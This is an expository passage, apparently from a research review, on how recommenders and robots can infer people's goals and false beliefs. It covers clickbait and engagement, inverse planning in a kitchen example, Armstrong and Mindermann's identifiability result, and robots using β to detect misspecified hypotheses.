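Ranking by clicks puts A first, although B satisfies four times as many people. *Clicks can be Cheating* (2020) explains such cases by separating what users see before they click, such as a title or thumbnail, from the content that later determines whether they are satisfied. More data won't correct the ranking, because A's click rate will settle at 60 per cent. *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation* (2023) points out that sellers can make the problem worse, because most platforms let them write their own descriptions and a ranking based on clicks rewards exaggeration.

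If the people who clicked on A expected to like it, they had a false belief about the item, and the recommender wrongly assumed that they knew what they were choosing. But the table alone isn't enough to establish this, because some of them may have known they probably wouldn't like A and clicked anyway, since a click takes almost no effort. To find out, someone has to ask people what they expect before they choose.

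In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) measured users' beliefs on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films. Over about six months in 2021, they asked users to predict how they would rate films they hadn't seen, and how certain they were. The main analysis covers 1,006 people. On average, the predicted ratings equalled the ratings people gave after watching, and the predictions were further off when people felt less certain. Users were often wrong about particular films, but they didn't systematically overestimate or underestimate how much they would like them. They were also experienced users who had each rated over 100 films, and the site had no reason to oversell anything. False beliefs are probably more common where sellers compete for clicks.

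The people who never clicked on B are harder to study. Some of those 700 might have enjoyed it, but they left no rating to show that the dull title put them off. Similarly, people may ignore a job advertisement because they dislike the job or because they think they have no chance of getting it. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) estimates separately how much a job seeker would like a job and how likely they are to be hired. It reports two field experiments, in which 102,314 job seekers in 2022 and 150,000 in 2023 received recommendations by email. The first experiment compared lists based on one estimate with lists based on both. A recommender that uses both estimates can suggest a job that someone has wrongly ruled out, but if they ignore it again, the reason is still unknown.

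### Impulse and considered judgement

People can also know exactly what they are choosing and still wish they hadn't chosen it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a recommender to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

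In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, an impulsive self and a considered self share control of one user, who goes through a feed item by item. While the considered self is interested, it gets an average value of v̄ from each item, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Each item also takes up time that the user could have spent on something else, worth W. The impulsive self ignores W. With probability p, an item makes the impulsive self want another, and the user goes to the next item without considering whether to leave. They call p the "moreishness" of the content.

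The considered self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v̄ − W from each. The impulsive self then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, which cost W each and bring no benefit. The expected session length T and the expected net benefit S are therefore

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second expression is negative, the considered self decides not to visit, and both T and S are zero. The table gives examples with v̄ = 2 and W = 1.

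| Content | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

A nine-item session can give the user 9 units of value or only 1, and a recommender that measures only session length can't distinguish the two. If it keeps making the content harder to stop consuming, engagement rises steadily until the user suddenly quits.

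Kleinberg and colleagues prove that there are only two possible reasons why the most engaging content isn't the best for the user. Either it is more moreish than the best content, or it holds the user's interest for longer but gives less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would be enough. Engagement is a good guide to benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, but data on session lengths can't show whether these conditions hold.

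The user in this model has no false beliefs. They correctly estimate the value of a visit and stay away if it isn't worth it. The recommender's mistake is about the user's goal, so a more accurate title wouldn't help.

The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues found some evidence of such a conflict. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. They asked the users about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it. Users rated the algorithm's tweets very slightly higher overall than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The tweets it chose also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend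 more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

This is evidence of a gap between what people engage with and what they say they want. The survey didn't ask what people had expected from a tweet before reading it, so the gap isn't evidence of mistaken beliefs. The conflict was limited to political tweets, so it doesn't show that engagement is a poor guide in general.

### Users who steer the recommender

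Recommenders usually treat a like as a reaction to the item alone. In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) argued that this is rarely true, because people who know an algorithm is learning from them can change their behaviour to influence it. A listener might skip a song they enjoy to avoid a week of similar ones.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* with a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657. Each person listened to songs for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip them. The researchers told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the tastes of the general population. Before the second session, they told some people that the algorithm would give more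 weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest neither. The player actually picked every song at random from the same collection.

People who thought the algorithm tracked likes and dislikes used those buttons on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who thought it tracked listening time. A platform that used these clicks to measure how strongly people felt would conclude that the first group felt nearly twice as strongly about the same random songs. People who expected personal recommendations also gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't, and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to train the algorithm faster.

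Participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that people also changed behaviour that nobody had mentioned. For example, those who heard only about listening time used the like and dislike buttons less than people who got no information. This is a good reply, but one result fits less well with the theory that people were trying to get better recommendations. If they were, information about the algorithm should have mattered most to those who expected recommendations, and the researchers found no clear sign of this. They suggest that people may bring habits from other music services, where they already expect likes to count.

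Afterwards, the researchers asked whether people try to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them in everyday life. About 47 per cent described doing so. During the experiment, one person had "liked" a song they hated because they wanted to hear similar bands. The 47 per cent figure is rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers and its results varied a lot over ten attempts.

Steering also makes it harder to compare two versions of a recommender. If a new version gets more likes, users may prefer its choices, or they may dislike them and be trying to push it towards something else. Users act on what they believe the algorithm does, and those beliefs can also be wrong. Participants in the experiment were told what to believe about the algorithm, so the results don't show how well people understand real platforms or whether their steering works.

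### Finding out why someone clicked

Asking people both before and after they use an item would separate these cases better than asking only afterwards.

| Reason for the choice | Expectation before | Judgement after | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief about the item | Will like it | Disappointed | A more accurate description |
| Impulse | Will regret it | Regrets it | Breaks, or no autoplay |
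| Steering | Won't like it, but wants related items | As expected | A direct way to ask for them |

The method can misclassify people who act on impulse, because those who don't foresee their regret will look like people with a false belief about the item. Data of this kind are also rare, though *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) provides some, including users' predicted ratings, how certain they were, and logs of what the site recommended to them.

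Large platforms mostly check their guesses about users by asking them afterwards. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in which randomly chosen viewers rate how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. The company's earlier rules for guessing interests had a precision of 48.3 per cent, meaning that viewers agreed with fewer than half of the matches the rules identified. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2 per cent. The survey shows that the old rules were often wrong, but not whether viewers had been misled by a video, had watched it on impulse or had been trying to steer the feed.

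The wording of the survey question also matters. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three questions on a large social media platform, each answered between 58,000 and 77,000 times. The first asked whether a video matched the viewer's interests, the second whether it was worth their time, and the third how likely they were to come back for more like it. Only the third clearly improved predictions of who would return the next day, raising accuracy from 78 to 83 per cent. But returning doesn't mean the viewer benefited, and a platform that chose its question by this test would drop the second, whose answers seem closest to a considered judgement.

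Surveys may also get few answers. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports very low response rates to a news recommendation platform's weekly surveys, even though its designers had kept them short. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest getting more out of a small number of answers by comparing satisfaction with session length. In their model, satisfaction eventually rises with session length if q is greater than p, and eventually falls if p is greater than q. A platform could use a small survey to find out which case applies, and then decide how far to trust its much larger store of engagement data.

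None of these surveys detects steering. A platform can test for it by telling randomly chosen users different things about how the recommender works, as Cen and colleagues did, and seeing whether their behaviour changes. The effects of a message may last for weeks. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment that showed a reminder video to randomly chosen users. Their conversion rate for fitness content was 2.0 per cent above its usual level that week, and still 1.0 per cent above it over the next eight weeks. These changes are small, and a change in behaviour doesn't by itself show whether people's beliefs, tastes or tactics changed.

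### Correcting the user's beliefs or the recommender's model

Better information about items helps with false beliefs, and the MovieLens experiment comes closest to testing this directly. Aridor and colleagues took the 750 films that the site predicted each user would like most and randomly divided them into three sets. They recommended films from one set, asked users to predict their ratings of films from another without recommending them, and left the third alone. People watched 1.2 per cent of the films in the third set. Asking about a film raised this share by 0.2 percentage points and recommending it raised the share by 1.8, so recommendations did much more than draw attention to a film.

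Recommendations also changed what people believed. When users were unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their predicted rating towards the site's. The change was larger for people who also visited the film's page to read about it. This helps users only if the site's prediction is good. MovieLens bases its predictions on ratings that people are expected to give after watching, but a site that relied on clicks would recommend item A and make its users more confident in a false belief.

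Explicit feedback corrects the recommender's model of its users. In a test with over 10 million users, Meta found that ranking with its survey-based model increased high survey ratings by 5.4 per cent, reduced low ones by 6.8 per cent and raised total engagement by 5.2 per cent. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports gains in satisfaction and watch time from a seven-day test on another short-video service. Bakhshi and colleagues found much smaller effects over 14 days. Sessions per user rose by 0.03 per cent, though "not interested" responses fell by 2.6 per cent.

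In all three tests, users' satisfaction and engagement rose together, so the tests don't show what a platform would do if the two conflicted, as they do when content is very hard to stop consuming. Following users' stated wishes can also have drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's tweets by what the user said they wanted, the selected tweets were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because the ranking left out tweets from the other political side.

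Editable profiles let people correct a recommender directly instead of through their behaviour. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) studies recommenders that summarise a user's tastes in ordinary language, so that the user can delete a dislike the system has wrongly inferred or add an interest in horror films. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) lets users type a temporary request instead, and uses a model trained on a language model's judgements to estimate which items fit it. With either tool, the listener who wanted more punk could have asked for it instead of liking a song they hated. But *SteerEval* (Zhou and Joachims, 2026) says it is still unclear whether current methods can follow such instructions, and argues that existing tests miss the more complex kinds of control people want, such as avoiding a topic that distresses them.

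A conversational recommender could ask users what they expect from an item as well as what they like. But if it only goes along with their stated tastes, it won't find out that they are wrong about a kind of music they have never tried. *Beyond Serendipity* (2026) had 14 people build playlists with three chat agents: one with tastes close to theirs, one with very different tastes, and one with no set tastes that tended to go along with the user. It asked people whether they felt their interests had widened, but their answers don't show whether their beliefs about the songs had been wrong. Measuring that would require asking them to predict how much they would like each song before they heard it.

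## Can an agent infer another's mistaken beliefs from its actions?

Asking people what they expect is the most direct way to find a false belief, but an agent can't always ask. A robot watching someone cross a kitchen has only their movements to go on. Those movements depend on both what the person believes and what they want, and the robot usually knows neither.

### Inferring beliefs and goals together

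Planning starts from a goal and some beliefs and works out what to do. Inverse planning runs this backwards. The agent lists the combinations of goal and belief that the other party might have, calculates how likely each one makes the observed actions, and updates by Bayes' rule:

P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, belief) × P(goal, belief)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The agent divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

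In the kitchen with two cupboards, someone moved the cups from the left cupboard to the right one this morning. The robot assumes the person is equally likely to want a cup or a plate, and equally likely to have heard about the move or not, so each of the four combinations starts at 0.25. The person walks to the left cupboard. They open it, ignore the plates and keep looking. Suppose the probability of doing this is 0.95 for someone who wants a cup and 0.05 for someone who wants a plate, perhaps because the plates are the wrong size.

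| Wants | Heard about the move? | At the start | After walking left | After ignoring the plates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | Yes | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Plate | No | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Cup | Yes | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Cup | No | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.82 |

The walk alone left three explanations equally likely. The person then ignored the plates, which nearly rules out two of them and raises the probability of "wants a cup and has a false belief" from 0.32 to 0.82. The second figure is 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.95 divided by 0.26, the sum of the same product over all four rows. The false belief is the one the person set out with. Now that they have looked inside, they know the cups have gone but not where, so it is still useful to tell them where the cups are.

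If the robot's M̂_B were a copy of M_A, it would consider only the two rows where the person has heard. From the same actions, it would assign the cup a probability of 0.68, so it would probably get the goal right. But it would have to treat the walk to the left cupboard as a random slip, and it would have no reason to mention the right cupboard. Adding the missing rows fixes this, but the probabilities would add up to 1 even if the truth were not on the list.

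### How closely the method matches human judgement

People seem to infer others' mistaken beliefs from their actions easily. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, using short animations of a student looking for lunch. The student can see a Korean food truck, but a building hides the other parking spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, finds a Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the animation.

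The researchers' model reaches the same conclusion by calculating what the student can see from each position, how that changes his beliefs, and which moves are worthwhile given his beliefs and tastes. In the model, he chooses moves by the noisily rational rule, and each step carries a small penalty, so a long detour is evidence that he hoped for something better.

Sixteen people watched 73 of these scenarios and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed at first. The table gives the correlation between their ratings and the predictions of four models.

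| Model of the student | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| His beliefs are always true | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs him nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| No mind, only direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The second row shows the robot that assumes the other agent shares its model of the world. It can't predict the belief ratings at all, and its predictions about desires are worse too, because it has to attribute every detour to the agent's preferences.

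In the last row, a simple formula that links movement towards a truck with ratings of that truck predicted beliefs about as well as the full model did. Baker and colleagues point out that the formula's predictions mostly fell into two clusters and missed the differences within each. Their second experiment gives stronger evidence for the full model. In it, 176 people had to work out the locations of three hidden food carts from the student's route. The full model's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with their answers, compared with 0.61 for the movement formula, even though the formula had 48 adjustable weights.

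These figures measure agreement with human observers, not accuracy, because the animated student had no actual beliefs to infer. The researchers left out five scenarios that made no sense as rational behaviour and chose β to fit the observers' answers. They acknowledge that people may expect others to be rational when those others are not, and a robot that reasoned like these observers would make the same mistake.

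Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Satisficing Mentalizing*, tested models that infer people's beliefs and goals from their actions on real behaviour. Participants steered a figure through six mazes, and in some conditions they didn't know which exit was the right one or couldn't be sure of the route. A model that evaluated every possible state of mind soon needed too much computation to be practical, and wasn't always accurate. Switching between simpler models, each with its own shortcut assumption, took less computation and predicted people's moves better. The full model needs so much computation because it has to evaluate every possible belief with every possible goal. If a maze has ten possible layouts and a person can divide their confidence among them in steps of 20 per cent, there are 2,002 possible beliefs.

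### Learning what someone thinks their actions do

People can be wrong about what their own actions do, as well as about where things are. Skalse and Abate found this kind of error very damaging to reward inference. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a way to learn such beliefs from behaviour, based on the idea that someone who looks clumsy may be acting sensibly given how they think the controls work.

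Inverse reinforcement learning normally takes the dynamics as known and solves for the reward. Reddy and colleagues did the reverse. They had people attempt tasks with known rewards and solved for T, the dynamics the person has in mind. They assumed that people choose according to three equations:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], where s′ is drawn from T

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

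The first equation, the soft Bellman equation, sets the value Q of an action equal to the reward the person expects from it plus the discounted value V of the state they expect to end up in. The second defines V as a smoothed version of the value of the best action available in that state. The third turns these values into the probability that the person takes each action.

Suppose someone has agreed to light the left burner of a hob with two knobs and two burners. Lighting it is worth 2 points and ends the task. If they think the left knob controls the left burner, Q is 2 for the left knob and 0 for the right, so they turn the right knob with probability 1/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.12. If they think the wiring is crossed, that probability is 0.88. Seeing them turn the right knob once therefore favours the crossed-wiring belief by about 7 to 1. This inference doesn't use which burner actually lights.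 An ordinary learning algorithm would use that result, and so would learn how the hob works rather than how the person thinks it works.

Larger tasks have too many possible beliefs to list, so the algorithm adjusts T gradually. It also learns a separate Q for each task, and solves

minimise −Σ log π(a | s), subject to δ(s, a) = 0 for every s and a

where δ is the difference between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation. Minimising the sum makes the Qs fit the person's actions. The constraint forces the Qs for all the tasks to follow from a single set of beliefs about the dynamics. In practice the researchers replaced the constraint with a penalty, (ρ/2)Σδ², which they added to the sum.

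An assistant can then help without knowing what the person is trying to achieve. It takes the person's action, uses T to predict the state they expected to reach, and performs whichever action comes closest to producing that state in reality:

a = argmin KL( T(s′ | s, a_person) ‖ T_real(s′ | s, a) )

If a person wrongly believes that the right knob controls the left burner and turns that knob, the assistant lights the left burner, because that is the one the person meant to light. The researchers call this internal-to-real dynamics transfer.

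The first tests of the algorithm used simulated users, whose beliefs the researchers could check. One user moved around a seven-by-seven grid with the arrow keys mixed up. The algorithm learned the user's beliefs about the keys well, especially when the mix-up was the same everywhere on the grid. Another user had to steer a moving point to a target but kept overshooting, because it thought the keys set the point's speed when they set its acceleration. The algorithm recovered this mistake exactly, and with assistance the user steered more or less straight to the target. In a third test, standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to find a confused user's reward when it assumed that the user understood the keys, but succeeded when given the learned beliefs.

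Twelve people then played the spacecraft game Lunar Lander for 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without. Their unassisted play best fitted a model in which the game ran more slowly, as if they underestimated gravity. With assistance, they landed successfully far more often and crashed far less. Their agreement that "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, although the assistant often replaced the actions they had chosen.

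The assistance clearly worked, but this isn't strong evidence that the players had false beliefs about gravity. The assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, and the study didn't compare it with an assistant that only slowed the craft. Players who understood the physics perfectly but reacted too slowly might also have acted as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that people know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because the real ones are too hard to think through. The difference matters for an assistant that can only give advice, because telling players about gravity won't speed up their reactions.

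### Why behaviour alone is not enough

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this problem is general. It models a person as a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes any false beliefs, biases and poor reasoning. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R). Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour.

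Some absurd explanations always fit a person's actions perfectly. The person in the kitchen might want nothing and open cupboards mechanically. They might want to open the left cupboard and ignore the plates, and be doing so flawlessly. Or they might hate everything they do and always choose the worst action by their own standards. A robot that acted on this last explanation would try to prevent whatever the person was trying to do. Watching for longer doesn't rule out any of these explanations, because each can cover everything the person would do in any situation.

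When several explanations fit the same evidence, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and show that the absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be, because a short piece of code can convert any explanation that fits the behavior into an absurd one. It also takes very little code to reverse both the reward and the planner, so the true explanation is hardly simpler than one in which the person wants the exact opposite. They conjecture that the true explanation is probably much more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify all the details of human bias. Even without this conjecture, the reversal argument shows that simplicity can't determine what someone wants.

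In their poker example, two explanations with opposite goals and opposite beliefs predict the same action. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two missing tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and think that the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think that his confidence means he has the tens.

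A more ordinary version of this problem affects the cupboard calculation. The figure of 0.82 assumed that someone who wants a cup and has heard about the move goes left only 10 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that half of these people go left out of habit, with the same 90 per cent probability as someone who hasn't heard. On average, people who want a cup and have heard would then go left half the time, and the same observations would give a probability of 0.60 to a false belief and 0.33 to someone who wants a cup and has heard. The robot might learn more by watching the next morning, since looking in the cupboard corrects a false belief but may not break a habit. This inference also assumes that people remember what they saw the day before.

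Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree about other people's goals and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions that don't come from observation alone. An agent also needs such assumptions, and some are much safer than others.

### Known goals

If the agent already knows what someone wants, it can rule out most of the absurd explanations. An experimenter who has asked people to land between two flags can be fairly confident that they are trying to. Reddy and colleagues tested how much this helps by comparing their method with an adapted version of an earlier algorithm that learned rewards and beliefs together. The adapted version did better than chance but much worse than their method. They also report that their method can in principle work without known rewards, but that it then usually fails to find the right beliefs.

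Observing an agent pursue one known goal is rarely enough to infer its beliefs. If someone only ever lights the left burner, a single strange belief about the hob could explain everything they do. In the grid simulations, the learned beliefs became more accurate as the number of different targets increased, because the same beliefs had to explain many journeys. In practice, one would also find out about Alice this way, by watching her play when she can see Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, but note that anyone who does this already assumes a great deal about how people behave.

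Knowing an agent's goals helps to separate what it wants from the other causes of its actions, but knowing them doesn't distinguish a false belief from slow reactions or bad planning. The doubt about the Lunar Lander players therefore remains.

### What the person could have seen

It also seems safe to assume that people's beliefs have some connection with reality. Reddy and colleagues used a version of this assumption: whatever a person expects an action to do, one of the available actions would really do. A user might then confuse the left key with the down key, but wouldn't expect a key to move them across the grid in one jump. The assumption made the estimates of users' beliefs more accurate when the keys were mixed up in the same way everywhere, but its effect was inconsistent when the mix-up varied from place to place.

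An agent can judge another's beliefs better if it knows where they came from. For example, if a robot noticed that a person was out when the cups were moved, it might start with a probability of 0.95 that the person hasn't heard about the move.

| Chance of going left for a cup after hearing of the move | Even chance they had heard | Robot knows they were out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
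| 0.5, because of habit | 0.60 | 0.92 |

The entries are the final probabilities that the person wants a cup and has a false belief. When the robot knows that the person was out, its assumption about habit hardly matters. An engineer with limited time might therefore do better to improve the robot's record of who was in the room than its model of how people choose. The record can still mislead, for instance if a housemate has messaged the person about the cups.

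### What people say

The person in the kitchen may ask where the cups have gone. Speech is a kind of behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too. The robot has to assume that the person is sincere and means what the words usually mean, but these assumptions are easier to defend than most assumptions about how people move around a kitchen.

To use what people say about beliefs, an agent has to connect their sentences with its own inferences from actions. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) used puzzles in which a player collects keys from closed boxes to unlock doors and reach one of four gems. A language model translated sentences such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1" into logical formulas, and inverse planning gave each formula a probability based on the player's moves. The results correlated with the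 ratings of 100 people at 0.93 for the player's goals and 0.92 for the belief sentences. But the method assumed that the player knew where every key was, so it couldn't represent a false belief.

*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024), by the same group, removes this assumption. The player can be uncertain or wrong, and rules out possibilities by looking in boxes. The model treats belief words as minimum probabilities, fitted to people's ratings: 0.2 for "might", 0.75 for "believes" and 0.95 for "must". In one puzzle, the player walks past two boxes to open the third, finds it empty and turns back towards the first. The model then assigns a higher probability to two claims: that the player originally thought the key must be in box 3, and that they now think it is more likely to be in box 1 than box 2. The model's ratings correlated highly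 with people's, including for sentences about false beliefs, while the ratings from GPT-4o and Gemini Pro, two leading language models of the time, did not match people's well.

In both studies, the sentences came from onlookers, not the player. The method can check a claim about someone's beliefs against their actions, but learning those beliefs from what the person says is a different task. An assistant doing that task would also have to allow for people who misdescribe their own beliefs.

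### Learned models and language models

All of these methods require someone to specify the possible beliefs and how people act on them. Researchers have also tried to learn this from data. ToMnet, a neural network from 2018, learned to predict the actions of simulated agents from their past behaviour. Pöppel and Kopp noted that it needed large amounts of artificial training data and couldn't clearly describe an agent's state of mind.

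Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, gave a network separate outputs for beliefs and desires. They simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 places. All the places are open, but each pedestrian may wrongly believe that up to five are closed. The network compares a pedestrian's long-term habits with their recent trips. If someone often visited a café but has stopped going, they may think it has closed.

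Halfway through a journey, the network picked the right destination 36 per cent of the time, slightly ahead of a Bayesian model at 35 per cent. It was much worse at finding false beliefs. Its F1 score, which combines how many it found with how many of its detections were correct, was only 33 per cent. It got 76 per cent of all the belief entries right, but guessing "open" every time would have got at least 79 per cent right, because no pedestrian thought more than five places were closed.

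The network also made little use of the beliefs it inferred. In the simulation, nobody heads for a place they think is closed. But when the researchers edited the network's belief estimate to indicate that the pedestrian thought their destination was closed, the predicted probability of going there fell by only about 2 percentage points on average. A version of the network with no belief output predicted destinations about as well.

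Doering and colleagues had the agents' actual beliefs as training labels, and they do not claim that beliefs can be identified from behaviour alone. Records of real people's movements have no such labels, so the researchers suggest using events with a known announcement date instead. If someone changes their route only after a public notice that a station has closed, the timing is evidence of when their belief changed. This seems promising, although the evidence would be noisy for any one person.

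Other recent work uses language models to supply parts of an inverse planner that people used to write by hand. *Who Knows What* (2026) compares several of these systems. BIP-ALM still needs people to specify the variables, while LIMP describes them in ordinary language. Both assume household scenes in which goals and beliefs concern the locations of objects. AutoToM finds the relevant variables automatically and builds a Bayesian model from them, so it could in principle handle a belief its designers hadn't thought of.

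*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) applies the idea to a robot and a person who are building something together and see it from different sides. For each structure the person might have in mind, a language model predicts what they would do, given their view. It then compares the predictions with what they did, and this comparison replaces P(actions | goal, belief) in Bayes' rule. The designer doesn't have to write a formula for human choice, but the result depends on the accuracy of the language model's predictions. If the predictions are based on knowledge the person lacks, Bayes' rule won't correct the error. The robot also infers only the person's goal, so if they put a block in the wrong place because they were mistaken about the one behind it, the robot may conclude that they are building something else.

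## How can an agent tell that none of its models of the other is right?

The methods in the previous section choose among hypotheses about another party, but the true one may not be among them. Suppose the kitchen robot thinks a person is equally likely to want a cup or a plate, but the person has come in to close the window. Each step towards the window is unlikely under both hypotheses, with a probability of, say, 0.02 if the person wants a cup and 0.01 if they want a plate. After ten steps, the odds favour the cup by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, so the robot gives it a probability of 0.999 and fetches one.

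Both hypotheses predicted the walk very badly. Someone choosing at random among five directions at each step would have taken each step of the walk with probability 0.2, ten times what the better hypothesis gave. Bayes' rule loses this information when it divides by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. The resulting probabilities rank the hypotheses, but they can't show whether any of them is right.

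In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) found this problem in a simulated robot arm that helps its user reach a goal. They moved the arm along the best route to a goal that the robot didn't know about. The probability the robot assigned to one of the goals it did know quickly rose to 1. If it had shared control according to that probability, it would have taken over completely and gone to the wrong place.

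### Using β as a measure of confidence

In noisily rational choice, β sets how strongly cost affects what people do. Designers usually fix its value in advance. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, had the robot infer β together with the person's objective, θ:

P(θ, β | choice) ∝ P(choice | θ, β) × P(θ, β)

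If some objective makes the person's choices look sensible, the robot infers a high β for that objective. If the choices look poor under every objective, only a low β can account for them, since it means the person chooses almost at random. Bobu and colleagues therefore treat β as the robot's confidence that it can explain the person's choices.

Suppose a person has two options, and one costs 3 more than the other under every hypothesis the robot considers. The robot is undecided between β = 0.1 and β = 2.

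| | β = 0.1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person takes the worse option | 0.43 | 0.0025 |
| Person takes the better option | 0.57 | 0.9975 |

The first row is 1/(1 + e^(3β)). If the person takes the worse option, the odds shift towards the low value of β by a factor of 0.43/0.0025, or about 172. If the two values were equally likely before, the low one now has probability 0.994. Taking the better option shifts the odds the other way by a factor of only 1.7, so it takes about ten better choices to cancel one worse choice.

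This works because the person's choice is the worse option under every hypothesis. If it were better by 3 under one of them, the robot could keep β = 2 and adopt that hypothesis instead, since it would give the choice a probability of 0.9975.

The robot flags a possible mismatch when the most likely β is below some threshold for every objective. Even without a flag, a low β limits what the robot learns. At β = 0, a choice is no evidence of what the person wants, so the robot's beliefs about the objective don't change. Doubling every cost and halving β gives the same predictions, so Bobu and colleagues put the objectives on a common scale to make the size of β meaningful.

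### Demonstrations and corrections on a robot arm

They tested this with 12 people, who each guided a real robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot considered 19 objectives, each a different weighting of three concerns: moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. It also considered nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100.

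| Instruction to participants | Among the robot's concerns? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right objective with high β, for 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low β for every objective |
| Keep the cup away from your body, from a new starting position | No | High β for avoiding the laptop, for some demonstrations |
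| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from one demonstration, the right one from all 12 |

The first two rows show the hoped-for results. In the third, some people happened to move the cup around the laptop while keeping it away from themselves. The robot was confident in the wrong explanation because it fitted the movement well. Others ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations gave a low β. When the robot used all 12 together, it still favoured the laptop explanation, but with less confidence than when people were really avoiding the laptop.

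The last row shows the opposite mistake. The best way to stay close to the table, by the robot's measure, was to lower the cup immediately and move it along just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually, which looked to the robot like a poor attempt at the right objective.

People can also correct a robot by pushing it while it works. The robot then has to respond at once, so Bobu and colleagues used a quicker estimate:

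β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, and u\* is the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the things the robot knows about. k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ sets how much people mind the effort. Suppose the robot knows only about the cup's distance from the table. Someone who wants the cup lower presses straight down, so u is close to u\* and β is high. Someone who twists the cup upright may also lower it slightly, but with much more force than lowering it that far requires, so β is low. The robot then changes its objective only to the extent that it believes the push was about something it knows.

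In a second study, 12 people corrected a robot that was carrying a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In the half of the tasks where the robot's model left out what people were trying to correct, the robot ended up closer to the movement they wanted when it estimated β than when it used a fixed value (p = 0.001). In the other half, the two methods did about equally well.

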